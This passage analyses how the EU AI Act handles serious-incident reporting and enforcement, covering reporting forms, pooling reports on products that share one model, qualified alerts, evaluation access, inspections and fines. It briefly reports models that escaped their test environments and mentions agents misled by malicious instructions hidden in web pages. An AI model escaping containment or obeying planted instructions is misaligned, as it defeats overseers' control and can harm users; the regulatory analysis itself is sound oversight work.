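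The reporting template for general-purpose AI models is further along than the proposed one for high-risk systems. The Commission published it on 4 November 2025, and its fields follow the information the Code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Laboratories must send their reports through EU SEND, the Commission's secure platform for such documents. The high-risk template has five sections, including administrative information and data about the system, according to OlarteMoure.

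Each form reflects what that kind of provider can be expected to know. The high-risk form starts from one product. The form for models also covers patterns that the laboratory noticed in its wider monitoring, including near misses, which would not require a report on their own. A laboratory that reports one death may therefore also have to disclose that its model gave similar advice to other people who came to no harm.

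act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes a practical flaw in the form for models. It has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, even though the Code requires all three. The law firm also reports the Commission's assurance that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. The doubt seems fair, because a report can contain exactly the facts that the AI Office would need to open a case.

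### Which of these duties apply now?

At the end of 2026, Article 73 requires nothing in practice. According to Latvijas Banka, it will apply from December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2028 for regulated products, along with the other high-risk duties. The separate rule for high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises does not apply yet either.

Providers of some high-risk systems may never have to report incidents. The exemption for high-risk systems already on the market seems to cover incident reporting, so if an old, unchanged hiring tool and its replacement discriminated in the same way, only the replacement's provider would have to report it.

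The duty for models with systemic risk, by contrast, already applies to models released since August 2025, and the Commission can enforce it. If the hiring tool discriminated against thousands of women today, the AI Act would not require the hiring company to report it. The laboratory would have to report it if its model was recent enough, posed systemic risk and had contributed to the discrimination, but it might not find out unless the hiring company or someone else told it.

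## How could reports about separate products reveal a fault in the model they share?

Suppose companies in Latvia, Spain and Sweden each sell a hiring tool, all three tools run on the same laboratory's model, and the model marks down applicants who have taken a career break. Each company knows only about its own tool, and each national authority may receive only one or two reports about one product. The laboratory processes text from thousands of customers and rarely learns who got the job. Someone has to compare the reports and know that the tools share a model to see that the reports may have one cause.

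Finding such connections is supposedly one purpose of incident reporting. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives as its first aim an early warning system that helps authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns". But it is referring to patterns in high-risk systems, and it does not explain how anyone would find a pattern across several companies' products.

### From a national authority to the Commission

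Under Article 73(11) of the AI Act, in the text published by the European Commission, national authorities must immediately tell the Commission about every serious incident, "whether or not they have taken action on it". They must do so under Article 20 of the general market surveillance law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). That article is titled "Rapid Information Exchange System", which is the alert network for dangerous products now called Safety Gate and formerly RAPEX. Authorities mostly use it to warn each other about products such as toys that can choke a child and chargers that catch fire.

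Article 20 is an awkward fit for incident reports. It requires an authority to send an alert when it acts against a product that poses a serious risk and the effects go beyond its own country. Article 73(11) also covers incidents on which the authority has taken no action. Presumably it uses the same alert system but makes the incident itself the reason to notify, since otherwise the words "whether or not" would have no effect. Even so, an official would have to report a biased hiring tool through a system designed for goods that shops can remove from sale.

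Market surveillance authorities use a second database, the Information and Communication System on Market Surveillance (ICSMS), to record their investigations, test reports and any injuries they know of. The general law requires the Commission to link the two databases so that officials don't have to enter the same information twice.

Neither database belongs to the AI Office. The Commission's department for justice and consumers runs Safety Gate, while the AI Office is part of the department for digital policy. A notification to either department legally counts as a notification to the Commission, so an authority can meet its duty before anyone at the AI Office has read the notification. The draft guidance does not explain who passes it on, and the section on the Commission's role is one unfinished line that ends with the words "Alert System".

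Some reports never take this route, because they go straight to the AI Office or fall under medical device law or NIS2. If one model runs in a hiring tool, a diagnostic device and a power grid's control room, its failures could be split across three sets of records, and the AI Act's channel might carry only the reports about the hiring tool.

### What the reporting form leaves out

The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has no field for an underlying general-purpose model, its version or the laboratory that supplied it. It has a field called "Model", but this sits between the description of the system and the catalogue number, near the fields for serial number and batch, so it clearly means the model of the product, as with a washing machine. The form also has fields for the software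 and firmware versions.

The AI form seems to be based on the one for medical devices, and in one place it still uses "manufacturer" for the provider. The medical device form has fields for the number of similar incidents and the number of devices on the market, which help officials judge whether a failure is becoming more common. The AI form leaves out both and has only an estimate of how many users the incident affected.

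A provider can still name the laboratory in the free-text boxes on what went wrong and why, and some will, especially if they want to blame the laboratory. But one company might write the model's brand name, another the cloud service through which it rents the model, and a third just "our language model", and a computer search would not match the three. The Act also requires a provider's technical documentation to describe any pre-trained components from other companies. An authority can request that documentation, but it has to do so one case at a time.

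Neither the Act nor the draft guidance requires the Commission or the national authorities to group reports by model. This is odd, because laboratories' reports to the AI Office do identify the model. The Office could therefore hold a laboratory's report about a model and twenty national reports about products built on it, with no reliable way to match them.

This would be easy to fix while the form is still a draft. According to the European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, the form is meant to harmonise what providers send to the authorities, and part of the questionnaire invited suggestions for improving it. Adding two fields, for the name and exact version of any general-purpose model involved, would probably help with pooling reports more than anything else discussed in this section.

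### Other information from national authorities

Incident reports about high-risk systems will not start until December 2027 and will cover only serious harm that has already happened, but national authorities have other sources of information.

The most useful procedure is probably the risk evaluation under Article 79. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. The system need not be high-risk, so a start-up's chatbot built on another company's model could qualify. The European Commission says authorities must inform it and the other member states of the results and of any measures they adopt. When an authority restricts a system, its notification must include the system's origin and supply chain. A sensible official would name the model's developer there,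 though the Act does not specify that a model counts as part of the supply chain. Other authorities must then share what they know about the same system, but they have no corresponding duty to look for other systems that run on the same model.

Complaints can arrive much earlier. Article 85, as reproduced in *EU AI Act*, lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has infringed the Act, even if they have suffered no harm. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 does not require it to send them to the AI Office or to other countries. A rejected job applicant has almost no way of knowing which model read the application. According to the European Commission, the AI Office's complaint form for systems it supervises at least requires the complainant to name the country where the incident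 occurred.

Equality bodies, data protection authorities and others that protect fundamental rights may be better at noticing problems that several products share. Article 77 gives them access to documentation kept under the Act when they need it for their work, and they can ask a market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system if the documents are not enough. An equality body that receives complaints about four hiring tools in one country might well suspect a common cause before any market surveillance authority does. But Article 77 gives it no direct way to raise this with the AI Office, so it would have to persuade the market surveillance authority to pursue the suspicion.

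The annual reports under Article 74 are unlikely to help much in spotting a fault in a shared model. They cover information that could matter for competition law and the use of practices that the Act bans, but they do not have to mention incidents. They also arrive months later, when the laboratory may already have replaced the model.

### An illustrative example

The value of pooling is easiest to see with numbers. The ones here are invented.

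Suppose hiring tools built on one model are sold in only three countries. Each country has received, on average, one report every two years of a particular failure, such as the wrongful rejection of applicants with career breaks. This year, each receives two.

If the reports are independent and arrive at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. When the yearly average is λ, the chance of exactly *k* reports is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. With λ = 0.5, the chance is about 61 percent for no reports, 30 percent for one, and 9 percent for two or more. A year with two or more reports should therefore happen by chance about once every eleven years, and few authorities would open an investigation because of it.

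Together, the three countries expect 1.5 reports and have received six. The chance of six or more is about 0.4 percent, or roughly once in 224 years. Pooling the reports gives the authorities a good reason to investigate, even though none of them has learned anything new about its own cases.

The 0.4 percent is the chance of seeing this many reports if nothing has changed, not the chance that the model has no fault. To estimate that, an official would also need to consider how common such faults are in models and what else could have increased the number of reports.

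The result is also fragile, as a few changes to the example show.

| What is different | Chance of so many reports by luck |
|---|---|
| Nothing: six reports, 1.5 expected | 0.4% |
| The laboratory changed the model halfway through the year, with three reports before and three after | 4% for each version |
| Two of the six reports are duplicates | 7% |
| Use of the tools has doubled without anyone noticing, so the true expectation is 3 | 8% |
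| Companies have always reported only a third as many incidents, so there are two reports against 0.5 expected | 9% |

Under-reporting at a constant rate makes real faults harder to see, as the last row shows, but it does not create false alarms, because it lowers the expected number of reports along with the actual number. A changing rate is worse because it can create false alarms. If a newspaper writes about biased hiring tools in March, companies may report incidents in April that they would have ignored in February, and the number of reports rises although the model has not changed.

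The Commission may receive several reports of the same incident. A company has to report an incident in every country where it occurred, each of those countries has to notify the Commission, and the laboratory may send its own report. The draft form has a reference number that the receiving authority assigns, and space to list reports under other laws, but no common European number for an incident. Officials would have to find duplicates by comparing dates and descriptions, in up to 24 official languages.

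Six reports would be alarming if a tool had processed ten thousand job applications, but might suggest that it works rather well if it had processed fifty million. Nobody has to tell the authorities how many applications a tool has processed. The laboratory knows how much text each customer sends but often not what it is for, while the hiring company knows how many applications it has ranked but not how many its competitors have. The expected number of 0.5 therefore has to be estimated without complete usage figures, and in the first years of reporting there will be no past experience to base it on.

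If the laboratory has replaced the model, pooling all the reports could mix a fault that no longer exists with one that does, but separating them by model version can leave too few reports per version to draw useful conclusions. The draft form doesn't allow officials to separate them this way, because it records the version of the hiring tool rather than of the model, and the tool's version can stay the same when the model changes.

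A sound calculation pools every country where the tools are in use, including those that reported nothing. The example assumes that the tools are on sale in three countries. If they were on sale in all 27 member states, with the same rate of reports in each, an average of about 2.4 countries would receive two or more reports in an ordinary year, and the chance that at least three would do so is about 44 percent. An official who noticed three countries with two reports each and pooled only those would be mistaking chance for a pattern.

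Checking many models at once raises a similar problem. If the AI Office watched 50 models for 20 kinds of failure, it would make 1,000 comparisons. With the numbers in the example, four or five would look as suspicious as this one every year by chance. The Office should probably treat such a result as a reason to read the six reports closely and test the model, not as evidence against the laboratory.

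### Is it really the model?

If the increase is real and all the tools reject people with career breaks, the model they share is an obvious possible cause, but the tools may have other things in common.

The tools may share a *prompt*, the written instructions that a company gives the model. Many small companies start from the same published example, and if it includes an instruction to prefer "continuous experience", every tool that copied it will mark down parents who stayed at home. The tools may share a *fine-tune*, if the same contractor trained the model further for each of them on the same old hiring decisions. They may also use the same software to convert PDFs into text, and it may scramble the dates. The fault may also lie with the users. Recruiters in all three countries might set the tool to reject everyone below a certain score, against the instructions.

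An investigator can separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time. The Latvian authority in the earlier example had already replaced the company's instructions with a single line and found that the bias remained, which suggested that the prompt was not the cause. If the bias persists across different prompts, the model is probably responsible. An investigator can also keep the prompt and swap in another laboratory's model. If the bias still appears, the prompt is probably responsible. Testing the model with and without the contractor's fine-tune can show whether the fine-tune is the source.

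These tests do not always show whether the model is at fault. A prompt and a model can each be harmless alone but cause problems together. Two laboratories' models may also share a bias because they learned from much the same text. Swapping one for the other would then leave the bias in place, and an investigator could wrongly clear the model. The tests also require the model version that was running at the time, which the laboratory may have retired.

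A shared fault is also easy to miss because it can cause failures that look unrelated. A model that tends to overlook the word "not" might lead one product to reject a qualified applicant and another to approve an unsafe repair. The draft form classifies incidents by the harm they caused, so these two would go into different categories, and only the name of the model would connect them.

The reports also contain someone's theory of the cause. Because the draft guidance excludes harm from unexpected user errors, a provider that blames the recruiter may decide it has nothing to report. The form has a category for a final report on a "non-reportable incident", with a box for the reasons. An authority looking for patterns should probably keep these reports and count them separately, because if ten companies each blame their users for the same mistake, they may be describing a fault in the model.

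The draft's "large scale" test for infringements of fundamental rights may also miss faults in a shared model, because each provider apparently judges scale for its own product. If a model wrongly rejects 20 job applicants in each of 300 small companies' tools, each company may find its own 20 cases too few to report, although the model has wrongly rejected 6,000 people in total.

### When a downstream provider complains

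A suspicion about a model has to reach the AI Office to be useful, because only that office can enforce the rules on models. Under Article 88(2), a national authority can ask the Commission to act. Under Article 89(2), downstream providers, such as the hiring company, can lodge a complaint themselves.

According to ai-act-law.eu, the complaint must give reasons and include at least the point of contact of the model's provider, the relevant facts, the provisions concerned, and why the company believes that the provider has infringed them. The company can add anything else it considers relevant. The European Commission also wants an explanation of why the complainant counts as a downstream provider. It accepts complaints in any official EU language and encourages supporting evidence. Complaints cannot be anonymous, though the Commission promises to treat them confidentially. (Someone who works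 for the laboratory or the hiring company may be able to use the AI Office's separate whistleblower tool, which does allow anonymity.)

One advantage of these complaints over incident reports is that each must identify the laboratory. If five hiring companies complained about the same model, the AI Office could see the connection at once, even if none of the companies knew about the others.

But a downstream provider must allege that the laboratory has broken Articles 53 to 55, and a faulty model is not in itself a breach of those articles. The hiring company would have a fairly clear case if the laboratory had withheld the documentation it owes to downstream providers. If the laboratory has supplied all its documents but the model ranks women lower than men, the case would be harder to make. For a model with systemic risk, the company could argue, for example, that the laboratory failed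 to assess or reduce that risk properly, but bias in hiring may not count as a systemic risk. For a less powerful model, the company may have no provision to cite.

The Commission opened the channel on 31 July 2026. Because it handles complaints confidentially, outsiders have little way of knowing how many companies have used it. A low number would not prove much, because many of these companies depend heavily on the laboratories they would be complaining about.

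### Qualified alerts

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, its formal warning about a model, without alleging a breach. A downstream provider's complaint must allege one, so an alert is better suited to a fault that appears in many products when nobody yet knows whether the laboratory did anything wrong.

According to ai-act-law.eu, an alert must give the provider's point of contact, the facts, the panel's reasons and any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered on its own initiative. The wording is slightly careless because it refers to the provider of a model "with systemic risk", although one purpose of an alert is to identify models that the Commission has *not* yet put in that class.

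The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Any panel member can start preparing one without waiting for the AI Office to ask. The chair can ask for a public hearing to gather evidence from companies or other outsiders if at least three members want one. The alert then needs the votes of at least 31 of the 60 members. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, which it can also use to correct or withdraw alerts.

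The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers over the model or close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, so the process may take longer. The Office doesn't have to take any measure, but it must inform the AI Board before it does. Two weeks is still much shorter than the four months it has to answer a national authority's request about a chatbot.

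The panel's main difficulty is likely to be getting evidence. The implementing regulation does not give it access to incident reports from either national authorities or laboratories. If the panel wants documents from a laboratory, the member leading the task needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and must show that the task would be impossible without the documents. The AI Office then decides whether to request them. Only the two or three experts working on the task may see the laboratory's response, and they must declare that they will use it only for the stated purpose. It is hard to see how the other members could judge the evidence before voting on an alert.

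The payment rules may also discourage alerts. The regulation provides for paying experts for tasks that the AI Office requests, but a member who prepares an alert on their own initiative is apparently unpaid, even if the work takes weeks.

National authorities can ask the panel for support with their own investigations if they explain why they need it. The AI Office decides within two weeks of a complete request, considering how much time the experts have and whether every member state gets a fair share of it. If Latvia asked for help testing its hiring tool and Spain asked about a different tool a month later, the panel's experts could be the first to notice that both tools ran on the same model. This would depend on the same experts handling both requests, or on the experts talking to each other as far as their duty of confidentiality allows.

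Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts to monitor models during the year before it gained its full powers in August 2026. But it did not appoint the panel that issues them until 1 June 2026, so nobody could have issued one for the first ten of those twelve months.

The panel does not appear to have issued an alert since then either. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which describes the panel's work up to late November 2026, mentions none. The panel has instead contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped their test environments. Those incidents were already well known, so they did not test whether the panel could find a fault nobody had noticed. At the November meeting, its members were still settling the scope of their first work on evaluations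 and on several kinds of risk.

The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the members' areas of expertise, including model testing, risk assessment, cyberattacks and measuring training compute. The list does not include statistical monitoring of incident reports, the kind of work in the example with three countries, though some of the 60 members may well know how to do it.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office presented a review of technological developments, including incidents, to the advisory forum in November, and that member states compared their experience of market surveillance at an AI Board meeting two days later. Such discussions could reveal a shared fault, but they rely on someone remembering the relevant case at the right time.

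### Proposals for better reporting, and objections to them

Research on incident reporting for general-purpose AI consists mostly of proposals. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed the literature and examined nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries. They identified seven design choices, including who reports and to whom, whether near misses count, whether reporters can remain anonymous, and what happens after a report. They wrote for the United States, but their list is also useful for Europe. The AI Act specifies in great detail who must report, but it barely covers what happens after a report, at least when several products are involved.

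*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, is more helpful for finding the cause. It draws on the study of accidents in other complex systems and sorts causes into three kinds: those in the system itself, such as its training data; those in its surroundings, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page; and errors in how the agent understood its task. To tell them apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. The draft EU form requests none of these directly. A company could attach them or keep them for the authority, but only if it knew in time that it should.

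*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) draws on software security, where outsiders have reported flaws for decades. It proposes standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect. This infrastructure would do the reverse of pooling by sending one report to many recipients. Once the Latvian authority had traced a bias to the model, every company that used the model would receive a warning instead of having to discover the bias separately.

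Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticize EU rules for assuming that each incident involves one system. Their criticism also affects the design of the form, which would need room for several models because two agents built on different models could cause harm together.

None of this work measures how many faults pooled reports would have found, or how much sooner. That would be difficult to study before the reports exist, so the case for pooling relies on analogy with other industries and on arithmetic like that in the example.

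There are reasonable objections to collecting this information. Naming the model adds little work, because a company that rents one usually has to specify the version in its software anyway. Keeping logs for months is more expensive, and for a company with fifteen employees it may also create a data protection problem, since a hiring tool's logs are full of job applications. The Commission would also need people who understand both the products and the models to remove duplicates, translate descriptions and read the reports flagged by statistical analysis.

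Confidentiality is a more serious objection. Many companies do not advertise which laboratory's model they use, and a list of incidents by model would interest the laboratories' competitors and quite possibly attackers. Safety Gate has a public website, so it is an awkward place for such information. But the AI Office can count reports about a model without publishing its name. It could give each model a code, tell national authorities only that other countries had reported similar failures, and release more once it had confirmed a fault. The Act already requires authorities to protect confidential information, so this would require a change in practice more than in law.

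The guidance also reflects a concern that authorities would receive more reports than they could use, and adding near misses or complaints would bring many more. Vague reports can hide the few that matter, but how much harm this does depends on the reporting form. A computer can sort a thousand reports in seconds if each names the model, its version and the type of failure. If they only blame "the AI", an official would first have to write to each company for those details.

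## What can the AI Office do once it suspects a breach?

The AI Office has one set of powers over providers of general-purpose models, in Articles 91 to 94 and 101 of the Act, and another over the AI systems it supervises, in Articles 75a to 75d, which the Omnibus added. A company that sells a chatbot running on its own model can face both. The first set would apply if the company failed to publish a summary of the model's training data, and the second if it failed to tell the chatbot's users that they were talking to a machine.

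Cases about models are likely to start with technical dialogue between the Commission and the provider. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes such dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not enough. However, Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Dialogue can produce a fix much sooner than a formal case, but outsiders cannot see what the two sides agreed, and the Act gives national authorities no right to take part.

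### Requests for information

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can request the documentation a model provider has to keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The provider must answer, and the Commission can fine it for not replying or for giving a misleading reply. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

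The Office can make two kinds of request for information about AI systems. A company may ignore a simple request, though it risks a fine if it replies with false information. A request by decision is binding, and the company can challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice. With either kind, the Office must send a copy to the market surveillance authority in the state where the company or its representative is located. Article 91, which covers requests about general-purpose models, has no such rule, so the Irish authority might learn that the Office was asking about a chatbot without learning that it was also asking about the underlying model.

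The Office can also order the company behind an AI system to preserve data and documents. The articles on models do not mention such an order. This is a weakness because a company may retire the model version that caused the problem before anyone has tested it.

### Testing a model

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance. The Office may also do so to investigate the risks of a model classified as posing systemic risk, for example after a qualified alert. It must consult the AI Board first, so member states can give their views but can't block the evaluation.

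The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the Commission can demand. At the lower end is an application programming interface (API), through which an evaluator sends text and reads the answers, much as a customer's software does. The Commission can also demand the source code, the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. With the weights, an evaluator can study the model's internal workings or train it further to look for abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can be as extensive as that of the laboratory's own employees.

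The Commission can also specify a minimum speed for the model's answers. An evaluation that needs 200,000 answers, one after another, would take a little over two days at one answer per second, but more than two months at one every 30 seconds.

The rules also let the Commission require the laboratory to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This stops the laboratory from seeing the test questions, but it would also make a leak or misuse of the evaluators' account harder to trace.

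The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, and find others through an open call or a public procurement procedure. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership and staff, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically exclude an expert. That seems sensible, because few people can evaluate the most capable models and many of them have worked for a laboratory. The laboratory can object to an expert. (The clause on dismissing an expert after an objection refers to the wrong paragraph, the same kind of slip as in the Omnibus.)

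### Inspecting a company

The AI Office can carry out remote or on-site inspections of companies whose AI systems it supervises. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms and files. Agence Europe compared these powers, as they appeared in a Council draft, to those in competition law. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask why the Office suspects a breach but may not demand its case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary.

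Articles 91 to 93 do not empower the Commission to inspect a model provider. If a laboratory withheld its internal test results, the Commission could fine it but could not use those articles to search its offices. If the laboratory also sells a chatbot, the Commission may be able to obtain evidence about the model through a chatbot inspection. Officials may use what they find in such an inspection only to enforce the AI Act, but the Act includes the rules on models. However, the laboratory would have good grounds to complain if an inspection officially about its chatbot was really a search for evidence about its model.

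Inspectors may also find little on site, because an American laboratory's European office might contain mostly lawyers and sales staff, while the engineers and their records are in California.

### Orders and commitments

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure from a model provider:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and legal representatives;
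- measures to reduce risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The word "request" is misleading, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

The list omits Article 55, which sets extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a laboratory failed to file an incident report, the Commission could fine it for the breach, but it is unclear whether the Commission could use Article 93 to demand the report. It would have to ask for the same facts under Article 91. The only condition on the power to withdraw or recall a model is that doing so be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably also expect a breach or a serious risk, since a recall could stop thousands of products at once.

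For AI systems, Article 75c sets out a more conventional procedure. The Office tells the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering, then adopts a decision that establishes the breach and, where relevant, orders the company to comply within a reasonable period. The Office must publish the decision, which the articles on models do not require.

Companies can avoid a decision by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In cases about AI systems, any company can offer commitments on any relevant part of the Act. A model provider can do so only if its model has systemic risk and the commitments address that risk, so a provider of a smaller model cannot settle a dispute about missing documents this way. In system cases, the Office can reopen the matter if the facts change, or if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information.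 The implementing regulation contains similar grounds for reopening model cases.

### Urgent measures

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures against a model provider before opening formal proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence must, at first sight, suggest a breach. The measures can include keeping the model off the market.

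The power to order interim measures is one of the strongest the Commission has, but its legal basis is uncertain. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures. They authorise the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, and a laboratory could argue that a temporary ban is a new power rather than a detail. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that it has only set out how to do so quickly. The regulation also sets no maximum duration for interim measures, and Article 101 does not list disobeying them as grounds for a fine. Unless the order also counts as a request under Article 93, the Commission might have to rely on the underlying breach to impose a fine.

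### The right to reply

Before fining a model provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The March 2026 draft allowed only 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The reply can be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes of evidence. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. Article 94 also gives model providers the procedural rights in the general market surveillance law (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*), and Article 75d does the same for system cases.

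Once the provider has the findings, it can see the documents they mention, with business secrets removed. Normally, only lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company can see the unredacted file, and they may not share its contents with their client. The file might include material from much smaller companies. For example, if the Latvian authority had forwarded the instructions that the hiring company gave the model, the hiring company should respond promptly when the Commission asks which parts are confidential, because the Commission may take silence to mean that none are.

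The provider has no right to see national authorities' internal documents or their correspondence with the Commission. Article 75d contains the same protection for system cases. This confidentiality lets the Latvian authority tell the AI Office frankly that it suspects the model but is not certain. The Commission may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement, so if it relied on Latvia's tests, the provider would presumably see them. The rule is harder to defend when a letter would help the provider. If Latvia had written that a rival's model showed the same bias in the same tool, the provider might want to use the letter to argue that the tool was at fault, but it would have no right to read it.

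### Fines

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a general-purpose AI model provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

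For AI systems, the Office applies Article 99, which also sets the maximum fines that national authorities can impose. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a compliance guide, lists the three levels: 7 percent or €35 million for banned practices, 3 percent or €15 million for most other breaches, and 1 percent or €7.5 million for misleading information. The highest level can apply to a chatbot that produces sexual images of real people without their consent, which the Act has banned since 2 December 2026. The same laboratory could then be fined up to €1.4 billion.

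Article 99 limits small companies' fines to the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 does not. The Omnibus, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extended most of the Article 99 relief to somewhat larger firms. A start-up with a turnover of €40 million would risk at most €1.2 million for an ordinary breach involving its chatbot, but up to €15 million for a breach involving the model that runs it.

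In system cases, the Office can also impose periodic penalties until a company submits to an inspection, answers a binding request or obeys an order. The daily limit is 5 percent of the company's "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" in the previous financial year. For the laboratory with €20 billion in annual turnover, that is about €2.7 million a day if "average daily" applies to turnover as well as income. If it applies only to income, the limit would be €1 billion a day, which a court would surely reject as disproportionate.

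Article 101 mentions periodic penalties in its rules on calculating the amount, and the implementing regulation mentions them in its rules on time limits, but neither gives the Commission the power to impose them on model providers. A provider that refuses to give evaluators access to its model therefore risks a large fine but not a daily penalty.

### Which implementing rules are still missing?

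Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 covers only cases about models. It took effect on 10 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026), eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers over models began.

The corresponding rules for AI systems do not appear to have been adopted as of early December 2026. Under Article 75d(3), the Commission "may" adopt an implementing act on access to the file, but under Article 75c(8) the same act "shall" specify the limitation periods, so the act seems to be both optional and necessary. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, has published comments on a draft of the act in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

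The delay should not stop the Office from opening a case, because Articles 75a to 75d already contain its main powers. If the Office and a company cannot agree on access to the file, the Office can set the terms by decision. The gap in the limitation rules will matter later, because the rules do not yet specify which steps restart the basic five-year limit in cases about systems. Cases about models have the same basic limit, but each request for information or other investigative step restarts it, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court.

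### Where national authorities enter a case

National authorities have more formal roles in cases about AI systems than in cases about models.

| Stage | Case about a model | Case about a system |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | No specific role | The home state's authority receives a copy |
| Evaluation or inspection | The AI Office consults the AI Board before an evaluation | The home state's authority receives notice of an inspection and may have to help |
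| Ban or recall | No specific role, though the Board hears of measures that follow a qualified alert | The authority for each affected market receives notice beforehand |
| Fine | The Board receives information "as appropriate" | The Office publishes the decision |
| Closing the case | A downstream provider whose complaint started the case can comment first | An authority that formally requested action learns the outcome |

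The AI Office also has a general duty to consult authorities "where appropriate", which is broad enough to include models. But the duty to give notice before a ban or recall covers only AI systems. If the Commission required a laboratory to withdraw a model used in hundreds of hiring tools, medical devices and school chatbots, the authorities that supervise those products might get no warning.

The last row also contains an odd difference between complainants and national authorities. If the fifteen-person hiring company had complained about the model, the Commission would have to hear its views before closing the proceedings, but the implementing regulation would not give the Latvian authority the same right to be heard if it had asked the Commission to act.

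### What can a national authority do about a faulty model?

A national authority can act only on the products it oversees, mainly through the procedure in Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*. If the authority finds that a risky AI system breaks the Act, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The company has 15 working days to do so, or less if the authority or sector law sets a shorter deadline. This applies even if the company's own work did not cause the problem.

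Suppose the Latvian authority still has no full explanation of the bias and sends the hiring company such an order on Monday 8 May 2028. The company has until 29 May. It cannot retrain the model, but it can remove names from the applications, add a check on the rankings, or switch to another laboratory's model. But career breaks and hobbies can reveal an applicant's sex even without a name, and a new model may have a different bias that the company has no time to look for.

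If the correction fails, the authority must restrict the tool in Latvia or take it off the market, and notify the Commission and the other member states. They then have three months to object. If none of them does, the measure counts as justified, and the other states must restrict the tool too.

An objection starts the review described in the European Commission's *Article 81*. The Commission consults the Latvian authority and the company, then decides within six months of the original notification. In this case the deadline would be 1 December 2028, almost eleven months after the rejected applicant complained. If the Commission approves Latvia's restriction, every member state must take appropriate restrictive measures; otherwise, Latvia must lift it. The deadlines are shorter for banned practices, at 30 days to object and 60 days to decide.

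The Commission reviews the national measure, not the model, but extensive evidence against the model would be hard to overlook. It normally examines the file only if someone objects to the measure, so an undisputed ban could get less of its attention than a disputed one. The national authority's notification also has no category for a fault in the underlying model, though the authority can describe one among the other details. The categories in Article 79(6) are banned practices, the requirements for high-risk systems, faulty technical standards and the transparency rules.

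Article 79 also does not help in every case. The high-risk requirements for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027, so an authority that finds a biased tool before then cannot enforce them, although equality law may apply. Article 82, reproduced on the legal website SpringLex, provides a separate procedure for high-risk systems that meet every requirement but are still dangerous.

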